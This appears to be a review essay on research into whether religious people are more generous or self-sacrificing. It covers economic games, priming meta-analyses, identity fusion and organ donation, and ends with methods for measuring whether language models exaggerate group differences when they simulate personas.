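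The researchers conclude that religious people are not generally more generous when no one mentions religion. But their samples of 713 Americans and 398 Swedes were too small to rule out a very slight difference. In the rounds without labels, religious people in both countries gave about 0.08 standard deviations more than atheists, which is not far from the 0.12 that a correlation of 0.06 implies. Other economic games also suggest a difference. Ruberto (2024), in *Divine Prosociality*, combined 39 dictator-game experiments and found that believers tended to be more prosocial. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Neuman (2014), in *Religious Pro-Sociality?*, tested 766 adults in Granada, Spain, and found that those with no religion played more selfishly in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing.

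Galen suggests that Christians assume a stranger is Christian. If religious Americans had assumed this about the unlabelled players whose hobbies they learned, and had favoured them for it, they should have given clearly more than atheists did. They didn't, although the hobbies may have drawn their attention away from the players' religion.

Once the labels appeared, every group favoured its own members. The table shows the average number of kronor participants gave to the player who shared their religion or atheism, and to whichever of the other two players they treated better.

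| Participants | To own group | To the better-treated other group |
|---|---|---|
| Christians, Sweden | 41 | 16 |
| Muslims, Sweden | 52 | 18 |
| Atheists, Sweden | 34 | 14 |
| Christians, United States | 35 | 18 |
| Muslims, United States | 43 | 16 |
| Atheists, United States | 32 | 17 |
| Christians, Egypt and Lebanon | 51 | 15 |
| Muslims, Egypt and Lebanon | 50 | 16 |

Atheists also favoured their own group, giving about twice as much to the atheist as to anyone else. Participants usually gave more to players who shared their hobby or their taste in films too, although this preference was weaker. In Sweden and the United States, they favoured people who shared their political ideology about as much as people who shared their religion.

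Among Americans, Muslims gave away about 10 kronor more than atheists in the round with labels. They gave 11 kronor more to their own group than atheists gave to theirs, and about one krona less to the other two players combined. Christians gave away 5 kronor more than atheists, split almost evenly between the Christian player and the other two. So most of the gap between religious and non-religious Americans came from Muslims giving to a Muslim. Averaging all religious people together would hide this, as would concluding that Muslims are simply more generous.

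Hallin and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier experiment by Jim Everett and colleagues, in which Christians gave more than atheists and treated Christian and atheist recipients alike. That experiment had only one recipient at a time. Hallin's team gave participants three recipients and a single fact about each, which may encourage participants to use that fact, so the design could exaggerate favouritism. But donors who have to choose between appeals face much the same situation.

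In all four countries, the researchers told participants that the money and the other players were imaginary and asked them to decide as they would if the game were real. Earlier work suggests that people divide imaginary and real money in similar ways, but hypothetical giving is still closer to describing oneself than to donating. Only 28 of the Swedish participants were Muslim. In Egypt and Lebanon the researchers found just five atheists, so they could not compare believers with atheists there.

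### Whether thinking about God makes people more generous

Even a well-measured link between religiosity and giving doesn't show that religion makes people generous. Billingsley and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, note that prosocial people may be more inclined to take up religion, or that an agreeable personality may make people both religious and prosocial. Saroglou considers it very plausible that kind people are drawn to religion or stay with it, and says that genetic and longitudinal studies support this.

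Because researchers can't randomly assign people a religion, they randomly assign reminders of religion, called primes. In 2007 Shariff and Norenzayan had participants unscramble sentences, and those whose sentences included words related to God then gave more in an anonymous dictator game. In 2016 Shariff and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 92 similar experiments. They concluded that religious primes have a small but reliable effect, mainly on religious people, and that obvious primes work better than subtle ones.

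van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, doubted this. The larger experiments in the meta-analysis had found effects close to zero. This suggested publication bias, which arises when journals print experiments that worked and the rest stay in a drawer. A small experiment produces a statistically significant result only if it happens to find a large effect, so the small experiments that reach print exaggerate. Van Elk and colleagues also found 14 unpublished manuscripts on religious priming that the meta-analysis could have included. Four of these supported priming, eight had mixed results and two found nothing.

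They then applied two corrections for publication bias to the same data. One, called PET-PEESE, starts by fitting a straight line through the results:

$$\text{effect}_i = b_0 + b_1 \times SE_i$$

Here *SE* is an experiment's standard error, which measures how imprecise it is. Without publication bias, small and large experiments should show the same effect on average, so the line should be flat. Publication bias makes the line rise as the experiments get less precise. The line's value at a standard error of zero, *b*₀, estimates the effect that a perfectly precise experiment would show.

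For all 92 experiments, *b*₀ was −0.002, which is practically zero. For the 25 that measured prosocial behaviour, it was −0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07. The slope for the full set was 1.98. A result normally has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, so the typical effect was about the size needed for publication.

The other correction is Bayesian. It starts with several possible forms of publication bias, such as journals printing non-significant results less often, and calculates how probable each one is with and without a real effect. It then weights the estimates by those probabilities and averages them. This method gave very strong evidence of a real effect, of around 0.3 standard deviations in the full set. It also found very little sign of publication bias in the 25 experiments on prosocial behaviour, where the straight-line method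 had found a good deal.

Most of the team preferred the Bayesian method but acknowledged that it assumes every experiment estimates the same underlying effect. That assumption is hard to believe when the experiments range from flashing words too quickly to notice to holding sessions inside a church. Van Elk and colleagues concluded that no correction could settle the question, because nobody knows how many results are missing or how much researchers' own choices shaped the published ones. They called for large preregistered replications, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. An experiment would need 766 participants to detect an effect on prosocial behaviour as small as the one Shariff and colleagues estimated after correcting for bias.

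In later preregistered experiments, Billingsley and colleagues found that explicit religious primes increased giving in economic games but subtle ones did not. Kelly also describes a preregistered project in which asking people to think about God or karma made them more generous, depending on whether they believed in God or karma. The scrambled sentences may therefore never have made people more generous, though explicit reminders do seem to affect believers.

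Kelly's six preregistered experiments, with 8,181 participants, tested whether being told to think about God makes people generous to everyone or only to their own group. In three of them, participants played a dictator game with a recipient who either did or did not share their religion, were told to think about God, and played again. In the other three, a randomly chosen half of the participants were given this instruction, and each participant could divide real money between themselves, a member of their own group and an outsider.

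Across the six experiments, participants gave more to their own group than to outsiders, and thinking about God increased gifts to both by similar amounts. Pasek, Shackleford and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups*, found the same in most of the groups they tested, which included Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews in several countries. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that belief in God itself makes people favour their own group. Believers do favour one another, but Hallin and colleagues found that atheists and people who like the same films do too.

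Because the instruction to think about God was explicit, some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to be generous. In Kelly's second design, each participant plays either with or without the instruction, not both, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The stakes were also low. In the first experiment, participants had 40 cents to divide.

Thinking about God for a minute is also different from being religious. Kelly suggests that religiosity affects behaviour mostly when something brings it to mind, and that the average believer may be "a person first and religious second". He cites a study of what its author called the Sunday effect, in which religious people were more likely than others to respond to an appeal for charity, but only on days when they had been to a place of worship. If Kelly is right, we should expect a low average correlation, because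 most laboratory experiments test believers when they aren't thinking about their faith.

### Differences between countries

The link between religion and helping also varies between countries. *Religious Prosociality and Morality Across Cultures* (Stavrova and Siegers, 2014) compared countries by how strongly society enforces religiosity. According to a summary in *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality*, religious people across more than 70 countries were more likely to belong to charitable organisations, and the difference was largest where religion did not dominate public life. The effects of religiosity weakened as social enforcement increased, and eventually disappeared. In secular countries, religious people were also more likely than others to condemn certain moral choices.

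A likely reason is that religiosity reveals more about a person where it is a choice. If everyone in a town has to attend services, the congregation includes people who would rather be at home, whereas people who attend when hardly anyone else does are probably sincere. The link is also likely to be weaker in very religious countries for a statistical reason. If nearly everyone gives the same answer about religion, there is little variation to correlate with generosity.

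The pattern counts against the theory that self-flattery leads people to exaggerate both their religiosity and how much they help others. People have the most to gain from exaggerating their piety where society demands it, so the theory predicts a stronger link between religiosity and helping in those countries, but Stavrova and Siegers found a weaker one. The reports of charity work may still be inaccurate, since believers in secular countries may have their own reasons to want to appear good, especially if they feel they represent an unfashionable minority.

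Comparisons across many countries nearly always rely on self-reports, because observing people giving money in 70 places is expensive. *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe* (Dohmen and Pondorfer, 2023) used globally representative data and found that followers of Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism and Judaism reported more altruism, more trust and more willingness to return a favour than people without a religion. Researchers had checked the survey questions against behaviour in experiments, which makes the answers more credible than ordinary self-descriptions. But a question can predict behaviour reasonably well overall and still overstate the difference between two groups, if people in one group are more inclined to exaggerate their good qualities.

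Hallin and colleagues ran hypothetical games with both Christians and Muslims in each country, which allows a closer comparison of country and religion. In the United States, Muslims favoured their own group more than Christians did. In Egypt and Lebanon, Christians and Muslims were almost indistinguishable, and both gave about half the money to their own group. Christians in those two countries gave about 16 kronor more to the Christian player than American Christians did, and about 10 kronor less to the other two players combined.

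The researchers offer several possible reasons. Norms of treating everyone equally may be stronger in the United States, religion may matter more to group identity in Egypt and Lebanon, and persecution may have drawn Christians in Egypt together. They also mention that some Muslims think the alms required by Islam should go first to other Muslims, but this can't explain why Christians in the same countries behaved the same way. Someone who saw only the American results might think strong loyalty to one's own group is a Muslim trait, but at least some of it seems to depend on where people live.

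## Whether religious people sacrifice themselves more readily

The gifts in these experiments were small or imaginary, but religions celebrate people who gave up far more, such as martyrs and those who nursed plague victims. A language model could easily learn from such stories the idea that devout people are more willing than others to die for someone else.

People can approve of self-sacrifice, say they would do it, or actually do it, and research on one of these is often taken as evidence about another. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014), in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, found a wide gap between approval and stated intention. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway train, but one person will die as a result. In one version, the train is heading for five Spaniards, and the participant can flip a switch to divert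 it toward himself or herself. In the other, the train is heading for the participant, who can survive by calling over five Spaniards. They will come to help without knowing that the train will kill them.

Of 41 Spanish students, 90% judged that dying was the more moral choice. But of 622 other students asked what they would do, 31% said they would choose to die in the version with the switch, and 50% in the version with the deception.

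### Approving of sacrifice

If nearly everyone approves of self-sacrifice, religious people can't differ much from others in whether they approve of it. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015) likewise found in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* that people approve of sacrificing oneself more than of harming someone else to get the same result. Religion is more likely to affect whose lives people think are worth a sacrifice.

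In *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation*, Ginges, Sheikh and colleagues (2016) gave a representative sample of 555 young Muslim Palestinians stories in which a man could be killed to save five children, who were either Palestinian or Jewish Israeli. Participants answered from their own perspective and from Allah's. Many were more willing to save the Palestinian children than the Israeli ones, but fewer showed this preference when they answered from Allah's perspective. Pasek et al. (2020) also found that believers in Fiji and Israel thought God would be more likely than they were to want a member of their own group to die to save outsiders.

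These results are evidence against the idea that believers think God cares only about their own side, but they are weak evidence of how believers would act. In the Palestinian stories, someone other than the participant dies, so the participant gives up nothing. And people who say that God values outsiders more than they themselves do are admitting that their own preferences fall short of what they think God wants.

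It is also unclear how much the answers depend on belief in God. Most people would expect a perfectly good being to be more impartial than they are, so an atheist asked what a perfectly good person would choose might shift in the same way. *In their God we trust*, a 2025 paper on trust between religious groups, adds that believing God wants kindness to outsiders may not lead to cooperation if people think the outsiders' religion makes them untrustworthy.

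*Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks* (Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan, 2009) examined approval of a violent kind of sacrifice. The researchers separated prayer, which they treated as a sign of devotion to God, from attendance at services, which they thought strengthens commitment to the group. In two surveys of Palestinians and an experiment that used religious reminders with Israeli settlers, support for suicide attacks was linked to attendance but not to prayer. In another survey, of members of six religions in six countries, regular attendance predicted a combination of willingness to be a martyr and hostility to other groups, but regular prayer did not.

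People who attend services often may already have been more attached to their group, so the surveys can't show that services make anyone more supportive of attacks. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it only tested the effect of a reminder. Supporting a suicide attack means approving of the victims' deaths as well as the attacker's. The six-country measure combines readiness to die with dislike of outsiders, so a high score wouldn't suggest that someone would die to save a stranger.

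Argo, who worked with Ginges on the 2016 research, made a similar distinction in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement. She said that collective ritual and frequent attendance had been linked to support for violence in conflict zones, while a growing number of studies suggested that religious belief can increase cooperation with people of other faiths. "Devout" could describe someone who often takes part in collective worship or someone who believes strongly, so the word is a poor guide to what that person thinks about sacrifice.

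### Identity fusion

Attendance may matter because it ties people to one another. Psychologists call an especially strong tie of this sort identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. Swann and colleagues contrast it with ordinary identification, in which a person values the group as a category and sees its members as more or less interchangeable. Fused people feel bound to the other members as if they were family.

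The researchers measured fusion by asking students how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 6, with statements such as "I am one with my country". *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes a pictorial measure, in which people drag a small circle labelled "Me" towards a large circle that stands for the group. They count as fused if they place the small circle in the very centre of the large one.

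Among the 622 students, each extra point on the fusion scale almost doubled the odds of choosing to die, which would raise a 40% chance to 57%. In a further sample of 85, more strongly fused students wanted to survive about as much as the others did (*r* = 0.02), but they tended to be more devoted to saving members of the group (*r* = 0.35).

Later experiments used the version with the deception to study how people decide. The table shows the percentage of students who chose to die at one standard deviation below and above the average in fusion.

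| Condition | Weakly fused | Strongly fused |
|---|---|---|
| Five potential victims, no time limit | 49% | 68% |
| Five potential victims, ten-second limit | 7% | 100% |
| One potential victim | 32% | 80% |
| Five potential victims | 57% | 76% |

The top two rows come from one experiment and the bottom two from another. Time pressure widened the gap between the answers of strongly and weakly fused students, which suggests that the two groups have opposite first impulses. The researchers had excluded 152 students who took too long under the time limit or answered very fast without one, but the pattern was only slightly weaker when they included them. The number of lives at stake affected only the weakly fused students' answers.

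When students thought aloud about the version with the switch, strongly fused students who chose to die tended to talk about their distress for the group. Weakly fused students who made the same choice were more likely to point out that five deaths are worse than one. Only 22% of the students in that experiment chose to die, so this comparison probably involves about 30 people.

The fusion scale measured students' fusion with Spain, not with a religion. When the researchers replaced the five Spaniards with five foreigners, fusion with Spain had no effect on students' willingness to die, so it didn't reflect kindness in general. Fusion seems to resemble parochial giving with much higher stakes, and a person who would die for fellow Catholics may be no readier than anyone else to die for a Hindu.

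### Sacred values and moral convictions

People might also say they would die for a cause because of their attitude to it, whatever they feel about a group. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared fusion with two such attitudes. A sacred value is one a person refuses to trade for money or any other material benefit. A moral conviction is a position someone holds as a matter of basic right and wrong. Neither has to be religious. Atran's examples of sacred values include both God's commandments and the presumption of innocence.

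The comparison covered six studies with 1,272 participants after exclusions, five in the United States and one in Spain. Three were about gun control and three about abortion. Participants rated statements such as "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control". The researchers then fitted an equation of this form in each study:

$$W = b_0 + b_1 F + b_2 S + b_3 M$$

Here *W* is stated willingness to fight and die, *F* is fusion with the cause, *S* is how sacred the position is, and *M* is the strength of moral conviction. Each coefficient estimates how much willingness rises with one attitude when the other two stay the same.

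Fusion was the strongest predictor overall. Its coefficient was statistically significant in five studies and narrowly missed significance in the sixth (*p* = 0.054). Sacred values and moral convictions were each significant in only one study. When tested separately, however, moral convictions predicted willingness in all six studies and sacred values in five. The three attitudes overlap, and fusion accounts for much of what the other two predict separately.

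Martel and colleagues acknowledge that fusion may have predicted willingness best because their scale for it was better, and that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups. The three attitudes together explained at most 28% of the variation in willingness. Agreeing in an online survey with a statement about dying for gun control is also very different from doing so.

These studies don't settle whether religious belief makes people readier to sacrifice themselves, because both causes were political. People can evidently claim to be ready to die for a cause that isn't a religion, but religion could still add to that readiness. A congregation could fuse its members to one another, and a doctrine could make a value sacred. If religion works by producing fusion, a statistical analysis that holds fusion constant would make religion look irrelevant even though it was the cause. Researchers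 would have to measure belief, attendance and fusion in the same people, ideally before and after some of them joined a congregation. Atran thinks religion and nationalism create conditions in which such commitment can develop but do not necessarily produce it.

### Shared suffering in secular groups

Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, argue that people fuse when they go through something painful or frightening together. They support this with an evolutionary model in which a group's chance of survival is proportional to

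$$S = hE + (1-h)P$$

where *E* is 1 if the group's earlier shared experience was good and 0 if it was bad, *P* is its success in a later joint effort, and *h* is the weight of the earlier experience. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and the members' efforts raise *P* from 0.2 to 0.4. For a group that had good luck earlier, *S* goes from 0.6 to 0.7. For an unlucky group it goes from 0.1 to 0.2, which doubles its prospects. Natural selection should therefore favour people who try harder for the group after a shared hardship. Nothing in the model depends on religion, although it also leaves out culture altogether.

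The researchers tested the idea in eight studies with 2,836 people, most of them members of secular groups. Among 725 football fans, supporters of losing Premier League teams were slightly more likely than supporters of winning teams to say they would die for a fellow fan in a trolley dilemma (*r* = 0.12). Among 146 current and former members of American fraternities and sororities, those who felt that their initiation had defined who they were also said they would sacrifice more for the group (*r* = 0.43). Among 380 American veterans of the Vietnam War, those who had shared harsher combat experiences reported more fusion (*r* = 0.20) and more willingness to help veterans in need (*r* = 0.18). The veterans were asked about supporting former comrades, not about dying for them.

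Brazilian jiu-jitsu clubs offered a more useful comparison. Some make students who earn a new belt run between rows of people who whip them with belts, while others hold milder ceremonies. Among 564 practitioners, more intense ceremonies were associated with slightly more fusion (0.14), and practitioners who were more fused were much more willing to say they would risk their lives fighting for the club (0.54). Nearly two-thirds had no idea what the ceremony involved when they joined, so they are unlikely to have picked a harsh club because they were already devoted. The football fans had more choice, and those who stick with a losing team may have been more loyal to begin with.

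People in secular groups say they are ready to make extreme sacrifices, so faith can't be a requirement for declaring such readiness. Whitehouse and colleagues did not compare them with members of a church or mosque, so their work doesn't show whether the two are equally ready. Every measure was also a self-report, which the researchers defend by saying that testing real self-sacrifice would be unethical.

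### Organ donors

Some sacrifices are recorded, such as living kidney donation, in which the donor has major surgery and loses an organ. Hospitals have lists of these donors, but many researchers still ask about intentions. *Perception regarding live kidney donation in the general population of South Korea* reports a survey of 1,000 people, in which 52% of those with a religion and 50% of those without one said they were willing to donate a kidney. Among the religious, 46% of the least dedicated and 56% of the most dedicated said they were willing, but only 52 people were in the most dedicated category and the differences were not statistically significant. When people chose possible recipients, 86% included their children and 7% included "others", the category that would cover strangers.

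Donation after death is a weaker test of self-sacrifice, because the donor gives up nothing while alive. According to *To give or not to give, and to whom?*, findings on who intends to donate are mixed, but atheists may be somewhat more likely to. Religious people seem especially concerned about whether the patient is really dead and has consented, so their reluctance may have little to do with selfishness.

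Similarly, *Revisiting the Relationship between Altruism and Organ Donation* found that more altruistic secular Israelis were more willing to donate organs or sign a donor card (*r* = 0.20), while among religious Israelis altruism was almost unrelated to willingness (*r* = 0.03). With 112 secular and 194 religious participants, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. Still, a model that treated refusal to donate as a sign of indifference to others would risk misjudging religious people.

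*Reasons for Renal Donation among Living Unrelated Renal Donors in Khuzestan Province* describes 210 people who had given a kidney in Iran. The country allows payment for kidneys, and about 60% of the donors said their motive was mainly financial. Another 19% named religious belief and altruism, and 17% named a mixture of all three. Most had little education and low or middle incomes.

This is weak evidence about religion. The researchers put religious belief and altruism in one category, so their results don't separate donors who acted out of faith from those who were simply kind. They also had no comparison group of Iranians who had not donated. Even if every donor had been devout, that would mean little in a country where most people are religious. A better test would compare the religiosity of unpaid donors who give to strangers with that of similar people who have not donated.

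### Rescuers and fighters

People who hid Jews during the Second World War risked their own lives and often their families' lives, usually for people outside their religion. Studying them is a natural way to test whether faith leads to sacrifice for outsiders, but the test is difficult to carry out. Counting devout rescuers would not be enough, because most Europeans at the time belonged to a church. Researchers would need to compare rescuers with neighbours who had the same chance to help and refused, but people seldom volunteer that they turned a family away. Interviews also miss rescuers whom the Germans caught and killed. Those who survived may describe their motives differently decades later, especially if others have honoured them for their faith.

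The behavioural evidence on fusion comes mostly from war. Martel and colleagues report that during Libya's 2011 civil war, militiamen fused with their battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for logistical work. Whitehouse and colleagues found that frontline fighters were more likely to choose their fellow revolutionaries than their families as the group with which they were most fused. Martel and colleagues also describe prison research that is more relevant to religion, in which fusion with religion was associated with costly sacrifices for it among inmates held for Islamist terrorism. But these inmates were an extreme group, and the result is about their fusion with their religion rather than how much they believed or prayed.

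The most direct comparison between religious and secular fighters comes from Atran, whose research group studied fighters in Iraq from the Islamic State and from the PKK, a secular Marxist-Leninist Kurdish organisation. Using psychological measures and physical evidence such as casualty rates, the researchers found that fighters from both organisations were more likely than regular soldiers or militia to fight regardless of the risk. Casualty rates also depend on tactics and equipment, and anyone who joins an insurgency has already accepted unusual danger. Still, the PKK's fighters took these risks for a secular cause, so a willingness to die in battle is poor evidence that a person is devout.

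## How to tell a stereotype from an accurate group difference

Religious people seem to help others slightly more on average, as the stereotype suggests, so a language model that predicts larger gifts from believers than from atheists is not necessarily relying on a stereotype. To find out, an evaluator has to check how large a difference the model predicts and how much its predictions vary within each group.

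Some psychologists use "stereotype" for any belief about a group, true or false. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals* argues that the accuracy of such beliefs is one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) reports that many studies of race and gender find roughly accurate beliefs, but that beliefs about age groups and political parties tend to exaggerate real differences. Because the evidence is mixed, accuracy has to be measured case by case.

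### Measuring the gap and the spread

Suppose an evaluator knows how much real members of groups A and B give, and has asked a model to play many members of each. The simplest measurement is the error in each group's average, which is the model's figure minus the real one. The exaggeration ratio compares the gaps between the groups:

$$E = \frac{m_A - m_B}{h_A - h_B}$$

Here *m* stands for the model's averages and *h* for the human ones. A ratio of 1 means the model gets the size of the gap right, and a ratio above 1 means it exaggerates the gap. A ratio between 0 and 1 means it understates the gap, and a negative ratio means it reverses the gap's direction. The spread ratio is the standard deviation within a group of personas divided by the standard deviation within the real group. A spread ratio below 1 means the personas vary less than the real group's members do.

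In this invented example, each person has £100 and decides how much to give away.

| | Real people | Model's personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, group A | £30 | £50 |
| Average gift, group B | £28 | £30 |
| Standard deviation within each group | £20 | £5 |

The model's average is £20 too high for A but only £2 too high for B, so an evaluator who checked only B would think the model fairly accurate. The model's gap between the groups is ten times the real gap, and its spread within each group is a quarter of the real spread. If gifts follow a bell curve, a random member of A gives more than a random member of B about 53% of the time in reality, but 99.8% of the time among the personas. Widening the gap alone would have raised the 53% to 76%, and narrowing the spread alone would have raised it to 61%.

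Psychologists made similar comparisons with people long before language models. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* compared how varied people thought a group was with how much random samples of its members differed in their self-ratings. People underestimated the variety in out-groups more than in their own group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) applies measures of this kind to models. It also checks how often a model imitating a particular person gives an answer closer to the group's typical answer than that person's own answer was.

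Researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. In the invented example, it explains 0.25% of the variation among real people and 80% among the personas. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. This percentage can't show whether the model made the gap between groups too wide or the spread within them too narrow, so it doesn't replace the two ratios.

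Models can also make groups too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that a model often gave very similar answers when it played groups whose real members disagreed substantially.

The exaggeration ratio is unreliable when the real gap is close to zero. In the dictator games run by Hallin and colleagues, religious Americans gave 1.7 kronor more than atheists when players' religions were hidden, and the true difference may have been zero. If a model predicted a gap of 17 kronor, the ratio would be 10, but with another sample of people it could easily have been 5, 50 or negative. Reporting the predicted and measured gaps with their margins of error is safer.

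The choice of human data affects how much a model appears to exaggerate a group difference. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared the severity of symptoms in simulated mental health patients with population data. The simulated gap between Asian and white patients was 42% wider than the real one, but 28% wider once the researchers matched the survey years for the two groups.

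### Why rare traits can seem typical

Bordalo and colleagues offer an explanation of why people exaggerate group differences. It builds on Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group, which means that this ratio is high:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{group})}{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{others})}$$

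The ratio can be high even if the trait is rare. People think of the Irish as red-haired because red hair is rarer elsewhere, though only about 10% of the Irish have it. They think of Floridians as elderly, though only about 17% are over 65. The same habit of judging by resemblance causes errors in the conjunction task.

This kind of error could easily arise with generosity. The table uses the gap of 0.12 standard deviations between believers and non-believers that observed behaviour implies, and again assumes bell curves of the same width. It shows what share of each group passes increasingly demanding thresholds.

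| Non-believers above the threshold | Believers above the threshold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.8% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 12.3% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.37 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.49 |

The ratio rises as generosity becomes more extreme, so the most representative believer is exceptionally generous, even though almost nobody in either group is. If the groups were the same size, 42% of the people above the 1% threshold would still be non-believers. Someone who pictures believers taking in homeless families, but can't picture an atheist doing so, is relying on a small real difference at most.

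In one version of Bordalo and colleagues' model, people multiply the true probability of each trait by *R* raised to a power θ, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For two bell curves of equal width, this moves each group's average away from the other's by θ times the real gap. The exaggeration ratio is 1 + 2θ, and the spread doesn't change. In another version, people forget the least representative traits, which often narrows the spread as well. A wide gap and a narrow spread can therefore have different causes, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

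The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group depend on which other group people compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 participants pictures of 25 girls and 25 boys for 15 seconds. In both versions of the test, thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green. Some participants saw boys wearing the same colours in the same numbers. The rest saw boys wearing blue instead of green, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. When only one group wore the less common colour, 46% of participants thought it was the most common, compared with 35% when both groups wore it. Similarly, a model might describe Catholics differently in a prompt that also mentions atheists.

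### Models' portraits of American political parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether models exaggerate in this way. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and say where they think each party stands. They treated the self-placements of Democrats and Republicans as the truth and compared people's guesses about the parties with those of six models, each of which answered 20 times.

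Their main formula for exaggeration is

$$m_R = (1+\gamma)\,h_R - \gamma\,h_D$$

where *m*<sub>R</sub> is the predicted Republican average, and *h*<sub>R</sub> and *h*<sub>D</sub> are the real averages for Republicans and Democrats. Rearranged, it says that the prediction overshoots the real Republican average by γ times the real gap. If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If the overshoot is the same for both parties, the exaggeration ratio is 1 + 2γ.

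People's guesses had an average γ of 0.44. The models' values ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If the overshoot were the same for both parties, the gap between them would be about 1.9 times its true size in people's guesses and 2.2 to 4.3 times its true size in the models'. The figures varied widely between questions.

Defence spending shows how representativeness might produce the error. The most common Republican position was 4, which 28% of Republicans chose, but the most representative position was 6. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans two points above their real average. On the general liberal–conservative scale, where 6 was both the most common and the most representative position, the largest overshoot was 0.89 points. This fits the theory, though this comparison covers only two questions.

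Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from the survey data. More than 20,000 Democrats answered some of the questions, which suggests that the researchers pooled many years of surveys. If the parties were closer together in the earlier years, a model that accurately described the recent parties would seem to exaggerate their differences. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, although *When Synthetic Users Fail* found the same tendency in two Claude models.

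Jeoung and colleagues also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with answers from 919 people. Most of the models exaggerated less here than on policy, with γ between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of them and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B. For Republicans, exaggeration was most noticeable on loyalty and authority. This part of the research had no human guesses for comparison, so it can't show whether models exaggerate moral differences more than people do.

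The researchers then tried three prompts that might reduce the problem. One explained the bias before asking the question, another asked the model to give reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with an explanation of the bias and asked for a revision. They scored the prompts with a different measure, κ, which is the model's value of *R* for a party's most representative position divided by the share of members who hold that position. κ is high when a model treats a position as highly distinctive but few members hold it. The table gives the results for the election survey.

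| Model | Ordinary prompt | Bias explained | Reasons requested | Answer revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Every prompt lowered κ substantially for the four older models, but the prompts made little difference to Qwen2.5 and had mixed effects on Llama 3. On the moral questionnaire, asking for a revision worked best for four of the six models and halved Qwen2.5's score.

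A lower κ isn't always an improvement, though. The survey respondents' answers gave a κ of 17.8, so Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were already below the human figure before anyone tried to correct them, even though γ shows they exaggerated. The measure also depends heavily on how repetitive a model is. If a model gives one position in all 20 runs for Republicans and never for Democrats, the researchers' correction for zero counts sets *R* at 21, however small the real difference is. GPT-4 and Llama 2, which had the highest scores, gave identical answers in all 20 runs on many questions. The prompts may have lowered κ partly by making answers more varied, without making the averages more accurate.

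### What can spoil a test

A model can match a survey and still exaggerate how differently groups behave. Self-reports imply a gap of 0.30 standard deviations between believers and non-believers, but the gap in behaviour is 0.12. A model that reproduced the self-reports exactly would therefore have an exaggeration ratio of 1 against the survey and 2.5 against behaviour.

The layout of a question can also create or hide a difference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the real answers of 15 countries. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*,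 found that when they reversed the options on a sexism questionnaire, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time. Rewording the questions had less effect, and most of the 17 models tested were about as consistent as people.

Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from a particular country would. Even with a prompt they had optimised on real answers, the models were on average almost twice as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. Some of that distance is unavoidable, because each reply must be a single option, while a country's average can fall between two. But a difference between a model's "Indian" and "British" answers doesn't show that either set resembles the answers of real Indians or Britons.

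Forced choices can also be misleading. Earlier research found that GPT-4o favoured lives in some countries over lives in others when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-point scale with no middle option and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced answers are therefore poor evidence that the model would favour anyone when it doesn't have to, though they may still matter if someone uses it for a task that requires a choice, such as deciding which donors should get a letter.

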